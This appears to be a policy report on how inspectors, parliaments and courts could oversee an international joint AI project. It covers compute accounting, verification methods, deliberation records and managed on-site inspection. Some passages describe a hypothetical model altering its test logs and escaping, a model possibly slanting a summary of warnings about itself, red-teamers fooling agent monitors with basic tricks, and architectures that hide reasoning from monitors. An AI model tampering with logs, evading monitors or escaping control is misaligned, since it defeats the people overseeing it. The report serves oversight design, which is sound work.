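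The model agreement also limits what the IAEA may learn and whom it may tell:

- It may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job.
- If a state considers design information particularly sensitive, inspectors can examine it on the state's premises instead of receiving a copy.
- A state can ask for a special balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out.
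- The IAEA may pass on what it learns only to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work.
- It may publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

A joint project could copy most of this. For example, it could draw a balance area around its most secret research cluster, where inspectors would count the chip-hours and the data going in and out without reading the code. (Inspectors would still need some way to look inside if the numbers didn't add up, which is a matter for managed access.)

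Most of the differences between chips and plutonium make chips harder to inspect. Inspectors can reweigh plutonium, but they can't measure past computing, so if a meter breaks, the computing it missed can never be accounted for. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing that a dangerous model requires, while the 8 kg threshold for plutonium stays fixed. Finally, inspectors can identify plutonium by its radiation, but a chip doing forbidden work looks from outside much like one doing permitted work.

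One advantage of chips is that few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Accounts also cover only what a state declares. Iraq had a full agreement with the IAEA and still ran a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA concluded that inspectors must also look for undeclared material. A joint project could likewise keep perfect accounts for nine data centres while training a model in a tenth that it had not declared.

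### What each method would show

Researchers have proposed many ways to check computing, and most fall into six groups:

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, with physical counts | How many chips there are, and where | What the chips do | Usable now |
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone moved chips or added cables | What the chips do | Usable now |
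| Network taps | What enters and leaves the site | Work whose results stay inside | Designed, not yet built |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work happened as described | Undeclared work | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip's activity resembles its declared work | The exact number of operations | Laboratory tests |
| Records signed by the chips | Which code and data ran | Whatever happens on a chip with broken security | Early versions, probably too weak against states |

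The natural first step is to register the chips and monitor them with cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that inspectors could visit data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could compare their count with the chipmakers' sales records.

Finding chips that nobody has declared is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Epoch located the facilities for only 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

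#### Network taps

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a tap for every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The tap computes a hash of everything that passes and sends inspectors only the hashes. The project keeps the data itself. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the project has to send the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer checks it without showing it to them. If the project has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a

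1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 96%

chance of finding at least one false record, however large the total is.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. But the device would catch hidden work only when the results leave through the cables, and a joint project might keep its best model inside the site and use it there for research. Further taps between the chips could help detect such use.

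Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler use of the network. Groups of, say, 128 chips have fast connections among themselves and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections are fast enough for answering users' prompts in text but too slow for an efficient large training run. This setup would suit a site that the project has declared for serving users only.

#### Re-running samples

Training software saves a copy of the model at intervals. Inspectors can pick a few intervals at random, load the copy saved at the start of each, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A small difference may come from randomness in the hardware, but a large one suggests a false declaration.

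A dishonest project could write code that loads a ready-made result from the training data, or declare the same work twice to fill a gap in its accounts. Baker and colleagues suggest tests for such tricks but warn that there may be others nobody has thought of. The computer that repeats the work also has to hold the project's code, data and weights, so both sides have to trust it, as with an information barrier. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computers "a tall order".

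#### Power sensors

Electricity meters seem an obvious way to count operations, since each operation uses energy. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Leaving aside cooling and other overhead, the most work a project could hide from a meter is

(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

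Suppose the declared operations in the example use between 1.5 and 1.8 picojoules each and hidden ones can use as little as 1 picojoule. The project could then hide 0.75 × 10^26 operations, which is more than the gap.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, for Nvidia A100 chips, a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work worth 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform less precise operations faster.) With the most help they considered, which included re-running the declared work under the observed conditions, the figure fell to 0.059. If that fraction held for the 100,000 chips in the example, the project could still hide about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, enough to train GPT-4 about twice.

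Power readings seem better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip while it answered prompts or sat idle, then looked for readings that didn't resemble those recordings. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training a model, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

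Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, did less well against disguised training. The detector in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Kimpson, Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98% accuracy with ordinary work, but detection fell to 43% for one disguise that wasn't in its examples.

Kimpson's method needs recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making these recordings, the detector can miss later training without giving any sign that it is failing. The test used a model with 168 million weights, about 6,000 times smaller than a model with a trillion. A joint project will be training models legitimately most of the time, so detecting training is useful mainly at sites where the project has promised not to train.

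#### Records signed by the chips

Chips could sign a record of the code and data they run. This would show more than any other method, but it depends on the same hardware security as model attestation. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in such security features, both its own and AMD's, in 2024. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

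#### Access instead of technology

Much of this research is about rival states that don't want each other's inspectors near their machines. A joint project is easier to check because its members own it and host its data centres. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Until better methods exist, inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and a power meter on every server, have the log copied to storage the project can't edit, and watch staff re-run a few jobs on the project's own machines.

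Baker and colleagues' other safeguards (interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence services) matter most if the project is willing to rig its own machines, because hiding a large run would usually require many engineers to stay silent.

### Private and political uses

Some abuses of computing power are too small to show in any total. Suppose a member government uses the project's model to write a million messages attacking the opposition before an election, each 500 tokens long. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model with a trillion weights needs

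10^6 × 500 × 2 × 10^12 = 10^21 operations.

If the chips run at 10% of their peak speed while generating text, this takes about 2,800 chip-hours, or 0.001% of the 216 million. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that small deployments could go undetected because they fall within the sensors' margin of error. Belfield mentions usage reports that show an auditor only whether a chip is in use. These reports would protect the research very well but reveal nothing about the messages.

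To find such uses, inspectors need a record of each request showing the account, the member state behind it and the stated purpose. They also need to read some of the prompts. If the model handles a billion requests in the quarter, the million messages are 0.1% of them, and a random sample of 3,200 prompts would again have a 96% chance of including at least one. But if a minister asks the model 200 questions about how to discredit a journalist, the same sample has less than a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

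Governments will object to foreign inspectors reading their prompts, because some will concern defence or diplomacy. As a compromise, a model on the project's machines could flag prompts about elections, parties, judges or journalists, and inspectors would read those and a small random sample of the rest. This method would miss a carefully worded request, so staff who notice one need a safe way to report it.

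A member could also take a large share of the chips for its own ends, such as training a private version of the model under the label "safety research". The totals by purpose would then look normal. Inspectors can catch this by comparing the code of jobs they select with the labels. They should also publish totals by member state, as well as by purpose, in their reports to parliaments.

### Who gets which part of the log

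| | What they see | Form | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | The full log, the sensor readings, and the code and prompts they select | On the project's premises; they take away the totals, the unexplained share and its margin of error | At any time, with a new balance every month |
| Parliamentarians | Chip-hours by purpose and by member state, the unexplained share and any improper uses | A short report from the inspectors, with rounded figures | Every quarter, or within days if the gap passes an agreed limit |
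| Judges | The entries for the disputed run or account, and the code if the case turns on it | An extract that inspectors have checked against the original log | When a case requires it |

Rounding the totals for computing power makes it harder to guess from them when the next model is due. A parliament can decide on funding just as well with figures that are rounded to the nearest tenth and three months old, as long as it hears quickly about any breach.

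Judges need exact log entries. If a researcher claimed that the project cancelled her safety experiment to free chips for a product, for example, the court would need the entries showing when the job stopped, whose account stopped it and which job took over the chips. It wouldn't need the rest of that day's entries or the code. Since cases can start years after a run, the project should keep its logs for at least the five years that INFCIRC/153 requires for nuclear records.

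## Should overseers see internal deliberations?

If the safety team asked for a month's pause in a training run and was turned down, an overseer would need the deliberation records to learn about the request and who refused it. A compute log would show only that the run stopped on a Tuesday and restarted the next day.

Inspectors should be able to read the record of any important decision, including the objections to it, and to talk to staff in private. Parliamentarians should get a short memo on each major decision, with the dissents. Judges should get the documents on the decision in dispute. Full transcripts can stay sealed until a serious incident or a court case makes them necessary.

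### What results and logs leave out

Suppose that in March the project's testers catch a half-trained model altering its own test logs, and they warn the managers. The next few days produce several deliberation records:

- A vote: the board decides to continue training, which under Forethought's plan the United States could probably settle alone.
- A dissent: two people on the safety team write that they would stop the run until somebody finds the cause.
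- An instruction: the Dutch government tells its delegate to vote against continuing unless the run moves to an isolated site.

In June the finished model escapes from a test. Inspectors have the March test result and the log of the run, but these fit several explanations of why the project continued after March. If the March warning never reached the board, the project needs a better reporting line. If the board had good reason to blame a harmless bug, not much may need to change. If the board believed the warning but continued because a rival was about to release a model, the member states need a new board.

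The public account of the Hugging Face attack had a gap of this kind. OpenAI's technical report in August 2026 listed the alerts its staff had misread. A month later, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the Times report.

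Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI about its security. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats complained in October that the company's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the two employees' warnings.

The full emails aren't public, so it is hard to judge how specific the warnings were. But they do change the likely remedy. A legislator who knew only about the misread alerts would recommend better procedures for handling alerts. One who had also read the emails would ask whether the release schedule had made executives unwilling to wait for better monitoring. Better monitoring might have helped, since Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when the company replayed it. (It is easier to catch an attack that the designers of the monitor already know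 about.)

### The candour argument

The usual case for keeping deliberations closed is that people need privacy to speak frankly. It has four premises:

1. People speak more cautiously if they expect outsiders to read their words.
2. Caution removes things that a good decision needs, such as half-formed doubts and unpopular objections.
3. This damage is greater than the benefit of letting outsiders check the decision.
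4. No limited form of disclosure would avoid the damage.

If all four are true, nobody outside the project should see its deliberations.

The US Supreme Court accepted the first two premises in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), saying that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It still ordered President Nixon to hand over tapes of his conversations because a criminal trial needed them, and had the trial judge review them in private first. The fourth premise therefore failed in that case. But Nixon had not claimed that the tapes contained military or diplomatic secrets, and a joint project often could make that claim about its deliberations.

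The first premise may not be true of everyone either. An engineer who knows an inspector will read her objection has a reason to write it down carefully, and her manager has a reason to answer it.

### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The best evidence on the candour argument comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. The committee publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting. The minutes name the members who voted against the decision and give their reasons, but otherwise attribute views to unnamed groups such as "several participants". The committee releases full transcripts, with names, after about five years.

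The transcripts exist partly by accident. Staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and most members apparently believed the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from the chairman of the House Banking Committee, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that typed transcripts of the earlier meetings still existed. He warned Congress that prompt publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and all later ones, with the five-year delay.

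Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they knew the public could read them. Such comparisons are rarely possible because committees that expect privacy don't usually keep verbatim records.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, read transcripts from before and after the 1993 change and recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal on interest rates. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after the change. Their votes were already public, so the change made only the discussion more public.

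In an earlier study of the transcripts, *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), Meade found that members disagreed with the chairman roughly 30% of the time in discussion but cast fewer than 10% of their official votes against him. An overseer who saw only the votes would have missed most of the disagreement.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied all 149 meetings of Greenspan's chairmanship, from 1987 to 2006. They used an algorithm that finds words which tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how much of every statement concerns each topic. They then compared newer members with veterans, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to win or lose. The effect of publicity is roughly

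(newcomers after − newcomers before) − (veterans after − veterans before).

This subtraction removes anything that changed for everyone in the same way, which matters because in early 1994 the Fed also began announcing its decisions on the day of the meeting.

Hansen and colleagues found both good and bad effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, the newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures than before, which suggests they prepared better. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to the topics Greenspan raised. To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how much each member's topics spread into what others said later. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, so Hansen and colleagues think the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

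This supports the first premise of the candour argument and part of the second. It doesn't show that publicity made decisions worse overall, or that it made them better, since influencing a conversation doesn't necessarily lead to a good interest rate.

A joint project might suffer more from conformity than the Fed did. A delegate whose government holds 2% of the votes and depends on the United States for chips has more to fear from contradicting the American delegate than a new central banker has from contradicting the chairman.

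Until 1976, the Fed's policy committee kept a detailed memorandum of each discussion and published it after five years. It stopped because it feared that new open-government laws would force earlier release. A joint project that expected early publication could also stop keeping records, so its founding treaty should require it to keep them, regardless of who is allowed to read them.

### Readers who can't publish

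Both studies are about publication. Nobody has run a similar test on a committee whose words go only to a confidential overseer. Researchers can't run one at the Fed, because US law bars Congress's auditor, the GAO, from examining its deliberations on monetary policy. The Fed's transcripts become public after five years, and the GAO can't read them before then. A joint project would need almost the reverse, with overseers seeing deliberations promptly, because a five-year-old transcript doesn't help anyone voting on a current model.

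Letting inspectors read the record in confidence would probably do less damage than making it public. Someone speaking in the project's deliberations might fear newspapers, rival states, her own government or the inspectors. If only inspectors read the record, she has much less to fear from newspapers and rival states. She can still get into trouble with inspectors, but mostly for things like ignoring a warning, and it is useful for people to worry about that.

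If the inspectorate has staff from all nine founding countries, a Korean inspector might read what the Japanese delegate thinks of Korea's security and report it to her government. To reduce this risk, the project could keep two records of each meeting. The technical record would contain the evidence, the warnings, the objections and the answers to them. The political record would contain what the governments want from each other. Inspectors would nearly always need the technical record, but they would need the political one only if they had reason to think that governments had overridden a warning as part of a bargain.

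Instructions to delegates should mostly stay with the government that wrote them. For example, the inspectors can see how the Dutch delegate voted and the reason she gave. If the Dutch parliament wants to know her instructions, it can ask its own government. Denmark goes further in EU matters, where ministers take their position on important questions to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels.

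### Memos, sealed transcripts and interviews

There are several ways to give overseers the substance of a deliberation without a complete transcript of it:

| Form | What it can show | What it can miss | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision memo with dissents | What the board knew, and who disagreed | Objections that people were afraid to sign | Inspectors in full, within days; parliamentarians without staff names or hazardous detail |
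| Sealed transcript | Who said what at the meeting | Conversations in the corridor | Nobody, until an inquiry or a court opens it |
| Private interview | Pressure, and warnings that nobody wrote down | Whatever people forget or would rather hide | Inspectors |

The decision memo is the most useful of these because it reaches overseers while they can still act. It should list the warnings the board received, the options it considered, the votes, and every dissent in the dissenter's own words. The board should have to answer each dissent in writing.

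A memo that leaves out dissents can be worse than no memo. In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, killing seven people. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because cold weather might stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them and faxed NASA a recommendation to launch that didn't mention their objections. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision later testified that they hadn't known of the objections.

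If people routinely record dissent to protect themselves, inspectors will stop paying attention to it. The project could ask every dissenter to state what she expects to happen and what evidence would change her mind. "This model will get round the network filter within a month of testing" is a much more useful objection than "I have concerns about safety", and inspectors can later check such predictions to see whose warnings tend to be right.

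Sealed transcripts are for cases where the memo turns out to be incomplete. An airliner's cockpit voice recorder tapes the pilots throughout a flight, but accident investigators normally listen only if something goes wrong. In the United States, they can publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the recording itself. The project could likewise record its board meetings, encrypt the recordings and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one the same day, so that nobody could edit it unnoticed. A recording would be opened after an agreed event, such as an incident at level 3 or above, or a court order.

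Spies would target an archive of recordings. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes the October arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom the Justice Department has charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The project should store the recordings offline and split the decryption keys, as Forethought proposes for the weights.

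A sealed record also helps only if somebody has a reason to open it. When members of Congress first wrote to OpenAI, they could hardly ask for two emails they didn't know about. Private interviews can provide that reason. If 4 of the project's 200 researchers know that the board ignored a warning, inspectors who interview 40 at random have a 59% chance of including at least one of them. Random selection also protects anyone who talks, because the inspectors interview 39 other people too.

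### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews work only if staff believe they can talk to overseers without losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 in a dispute over this issue.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Two of the three fired employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says a manager told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees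 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The third, Jasmine Wang, says the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she did so by mistake, using access the company had given her for recruiting and hadn't removed when she asked.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. It says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' open letter, but doesn't describe that breach.

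The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. While looking for the source of a leak about the design of OpenAI's newest model, the company's security staff asked the three researchers it later dismissed to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

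Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can OpenAI's other employees. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that retaliated against critics would have a strong incentive to deny it, so the denial shouldn't reassure employees much. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of the staff, but a sensible employee could well conclude that talking is risky without knowing which side is telling the truth.

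A joint project would have more spies to worry about than OpenAI does, and it would need to be able to investigate leaks. But it could avoid much of this dispute by settling beforehand how staff may contact inspectors. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers similarly asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

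The inspectorate should run its own messaging system, which project managers can't read and which keeps every message. Disappearing messages protect conversations from thieves, but they also destroy evidence of whether an employee acted honestly. If a manager suspects a leak, the inspectorate could search the messages and report whether they contain the secret in question.

The rules also have to cover which subjects staff may discuss with overseers. Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with the team, according to Hindustan Times, except in certain categories such as model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. This is clearer than having no list, but it would exclude much of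 what worried the OpenAI researchers. They feared that new architectures would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, making the models harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same worry might not be able to explain it to METR in detail. In a joint project, staff should be free to describe an architecture to an inspector in person, on the premises, even if neither may write the details down elsewhere.

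Finally, the project should have to give the inspectorate written reasons before it dismisses anyone who has been in contact with inspectors in, say, the past two years. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That policy is reasonable towards the public, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the evidence from a confidential overseer. The employee could take the inspectors' finding to a judge if they found the reasons false. Inspectors who found the reasons sound could tell her colleagues so without publishing the details.

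### Conversations with AI assistants

Staff may do much of a project's deliberation with an AI assistant instead of with each other. Suppose a manager pastes the March warning into the project's assistant and asks for a reply explaining why training can continue. The conversation shows, to the minute, when she had the warning. It also suggests that she wanted a justification before anyone had found the cause, although she might say she was only trying out the argument.

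American rules on government records would probably cover an official's conversation with an AI assistant. The law defines a federal record by its content and purpose, regardless of its form. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Managing Electronic Messages* (2015) counts emails, texts and chats as records if officials create or receive them in the course of government business. The guidance predates modern AI assistants, but there is no obvious reason to treat a chat with one differently. Officials who use a personal account for government business must copy the message to an official account within 20 days, which makes it hard to use disappearing messages without breaking the rules.

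Keeping everything for ever would be excessive. Under the National Archives' Capstone approach, agencies permanently keep the emails of their most senior officials and delete most other people's after seven years. A joint project could treat AI conversations the same way, permanently keeping those of anyone who can approve or stop a training run.

The candour argument is probably strongest for conversations with an AI assistant, since people use them to think aloud and try out ideas that they will reject a minute later. Inspectors therefore shouldn't browse these conversations. The records should stay sealed, like the recordings of board meetings, and an inquiry should be able to open only those about the decision it is examining.

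Inspectors need to see the assistant's replies as well as the questions. If the board votes after reading a summary by the project's own model, inspectors need to compare that summary with the original warning. In the March case, a summary that mentioned "irregularities in testing" but not the altered logs could have decided the vote. If the model that altered the logs also wrote the summary, the omission might be deliberate. Any warning about the project's own models should therefore be summarised by a person or by another developer's model.

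## How do inspectors examine secret material on site?

Inspectors of a joint project would have a lot to read on site, including attack transcripts, raw logs, training code and the safety team's objections. Somebody has to decide what they may access and what they may take away.

The rules for chemical weapons inspections are the best starting point. They let the host conceal secrets unrelated to the inspection, as long as it answers the inspectors' question in some other way. A joint project should copy this, but keep inspectors on site permanently and let the inspectors settle disputes over what is relevant.

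### Managed access at a pesticide factory

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets a member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would send the inspectors.

Suppose that a factory makes pesticide by a secret process, and a neighbouring country suspects that it also makes nerve gas. Under the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspection would go roughly like this:

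1. The host learns which site the inspectors want at least 12 hours before they land. The team can't include anyone from the host country or the country that complained.
2. The two sides may argue for days about the boundary of the site, but the host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of landing.
3. The host points out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors write a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place.
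4. The host protects its secrets. It may remove papers from offices, put covers over equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a few buildings instead of entering all of them.
5. For everything it has covered, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it isn't hiding a breach. It could lift part of a cover, for example, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.
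6. The inspectors leave after 84 hours, unless the host agrees to an extension.

Under managed access, the host decides how much of each covered item to reveal, so a determined host could probably hide something. But the inspectors' report must assess how much access they got and whether it was enough, which makes a lack of cooperation hard to hide.

Nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called a request for a challenge inspection "uncharted territory", because no state had made one in more than twenty years. The OPCW's experience comes from thousands of routine visits to sites that states had themselves declared.

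### What leaves the factory

The host's staff take the samples and photographs that the inspectors request, while the inspectors watch. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification* lets the host keep part of each sample and a copy of each photograph. The inspectors analyse samples on site where possible. If they need outside analysis, at least two approved laboratories must do it.

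Before leaving, the inspectors give the host their preliminary findings and a list of every sample and document they are taking. The host countersigns to confirm that it has seen the list. The host is not allowed to read the inspectors' own papers, which are protected like a diplomat's.

The OPCW then classifies what comes back. Its confidentiality policy, in the version that the OPCW (2018) distributed, has three levels:

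| Level | Damage from a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on the results of inspections |
| Protected | Substantial | Inspection reports, including anomalies |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Samples and their analysis, site plans, details of the production process |

The state that supplies information chooses its classification level, but other members still receive whatever the treaty entitles them to, however high that level is. A joint project needs the same rule, or its managers could keep a finding from parliaments by giving it a higher classification.

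Much of the most sensitive material never reaches The Hague. Plans and process diagrams can stay in a locked cabinet at the factory, where inspectors read them during a visit. If an inspector happens to see a secret unrelated to chemical weapons, she is not allowed to write it down.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also forbids staff to pass what they learn to any state, including their own. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission hears disputes between the organisation and a state over leaks.

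### A locked research cluster

Managed access could resolve a discrepancy in the compute accounts. Suppose that in one month, the project's most secret research cluster uses 8 million chip-hours that don't match anything the project has declared. The project says it used them for 400 experiments with a new training method that it doesn't want anyone to see.

The treaty tells inspectors to begin with the least intrusive procedure that could work. Here they could proceed as follows:

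1. Staff show the list of jobs, with the size and duration of each.
2. The inspectors pick some jobs and read their code, with the part that contains the new method hidden.
3. Staff run the hidden part on a small example that the inspectors have brought, to show that it does what they say.
4. If that doesn't settle the matter, one inspector reads the hidden part on a screen and takes no notes.

The inspectors should examine the largest jobs first and then sample from the rest. If 20 of the 400 jobs were forbidden, a random sample of 30 would have an 80% chance of including at least one. If the project had hidden all the forbidden work in a single large job, the chance would be only 7.5%.

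Some of the chemical weapons rules would work badly for an AI project. Nerve gas leaves traces in soil and drains, but staff can delete a file in minutes, so a 108-hour wait would be far too long. The treaty's exit checks exempt people and their private cars, so they wouldn't stop someone from leaving with a drive in a pocket.

The rule about relevance is a bigger problem. A chemist can usually tell whether something is relevant to nerve gas because the treaty lists the chemicals to look for, but nobody has a list like that for dangerous AI. The new training method might be a trade secret, or it might be the reason the model has stopped writing down its reasoning. If the project could declare the method irrelevant, inspectors would never find out which.

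Finally, the treaty lets the host sit in on every interview and object to questions. This would make it pointless to ask a project's engineers whether their managers had ignored a warning.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to host embedded assessments. METR (2026) reported the first in March 2026. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrain its AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its employees answered questions throughout.

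Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues add that the monitoring missed some of the agents' activity entirely and that fairly basic tricks fooled it. Anthropic fixed one of the weaknesses within a day. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's published sabotage risk report.

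At least one fault would have been very hard to guess without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester with a copy of the model would have had no reason to look for it. This is probably the best evidence so far for working on site.

The exercise was small, however, with one person examining part of the system. METR's account doesn't cover whether anyone acted on the alerts. The exercise probably belongs near the bottom of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe for AI audits, since one visitor can't rule out that a company is holding something back.

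### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanently hosting outside evaluators. They would have desks, company laptops and access similar to that of the company's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then also promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but committed to very little.

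Some of this has happened. Anthropic had a METR team in place by mid-October. METR has also published outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research.

At OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's agents, and they too found several new weaknesses. METR published this on 22 October, about three weeks after OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's technical contact. Such a short project doesn't yet amount to the standing access that Anthropic has promised.

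### What to agree before anyone arrives

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published their paper on 21 September, soon after the promises. It goes through what a company and its evaluators should settle in advance. Most of the same questions arise under the chemical treaty, often with different answers:

| | Chemical challenge inspection | Charnock and colleagues, for AI companies | Joint project |
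|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Up to 84 hours, after a complaint | Continuous | Continuous, with surprise visits to smaller sites |
| Access | Whatever bears on the complaint, with unrelated secrets covered | Whatever staff in a similar job can see, and more unless the company gives reasons | The same, but inspectors settle disputes over relevance |
| Staff | Interviews with the host present | Interviews, meetings and internal messages | Private interviews, and meetings on request |
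| Cuts to the report | The host proposes, the OPCW decides | The company cuts narrow categories, and evaluators state whether it matters | The host proposes, the inspectorate decides |
| Reporting | Confidential, to the states concerned and the OPCW's Executive Council | Detailed public report at least every quarter | Full report for the inspectorate, edited versions for parliaments |
| If nobody acts | The Executive Council takes it up | A senior manager, then the board, then in serious cases a government | The nine parliaments |

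Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to use three kinds of evidence, because each helps check the others. Documents contain the company's claims, direct tests show whether those claims hold, and staff know things that nobody wrote down. For example, OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' activity, but its monitors of the models' reasoning didn't run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator with only the document would have found the figure reassuring, while one who could also talk to staff might have asked which activity was missed.

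Live tests can disrupt real work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer label the evaluators' traffic to filter out false alarms. In a joint project, only one duty officer should be able to see the label. If everyone who handles alerts can see it, the test won't show how they respond to a real alert.

Some tests can start with less access. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, has suggested that evaluators could first write tests for the developer to run on partly trained versions of a model, and inspect the training itself later. The first step would be quick to set up, but the project would be testing its own models, so inspectors should at least be in the room.

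Keeping inspectors on site permanently is worth the expense mainly because AI systems change so fast. A monitor that passed its test in March may be applied to a different model with different permissions by June. Permanent inspectors can also check that a repair still works months later. If each visit needs the company's agreement, the company can invite evaluators when it expects a good result.

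#### Who may cut the report

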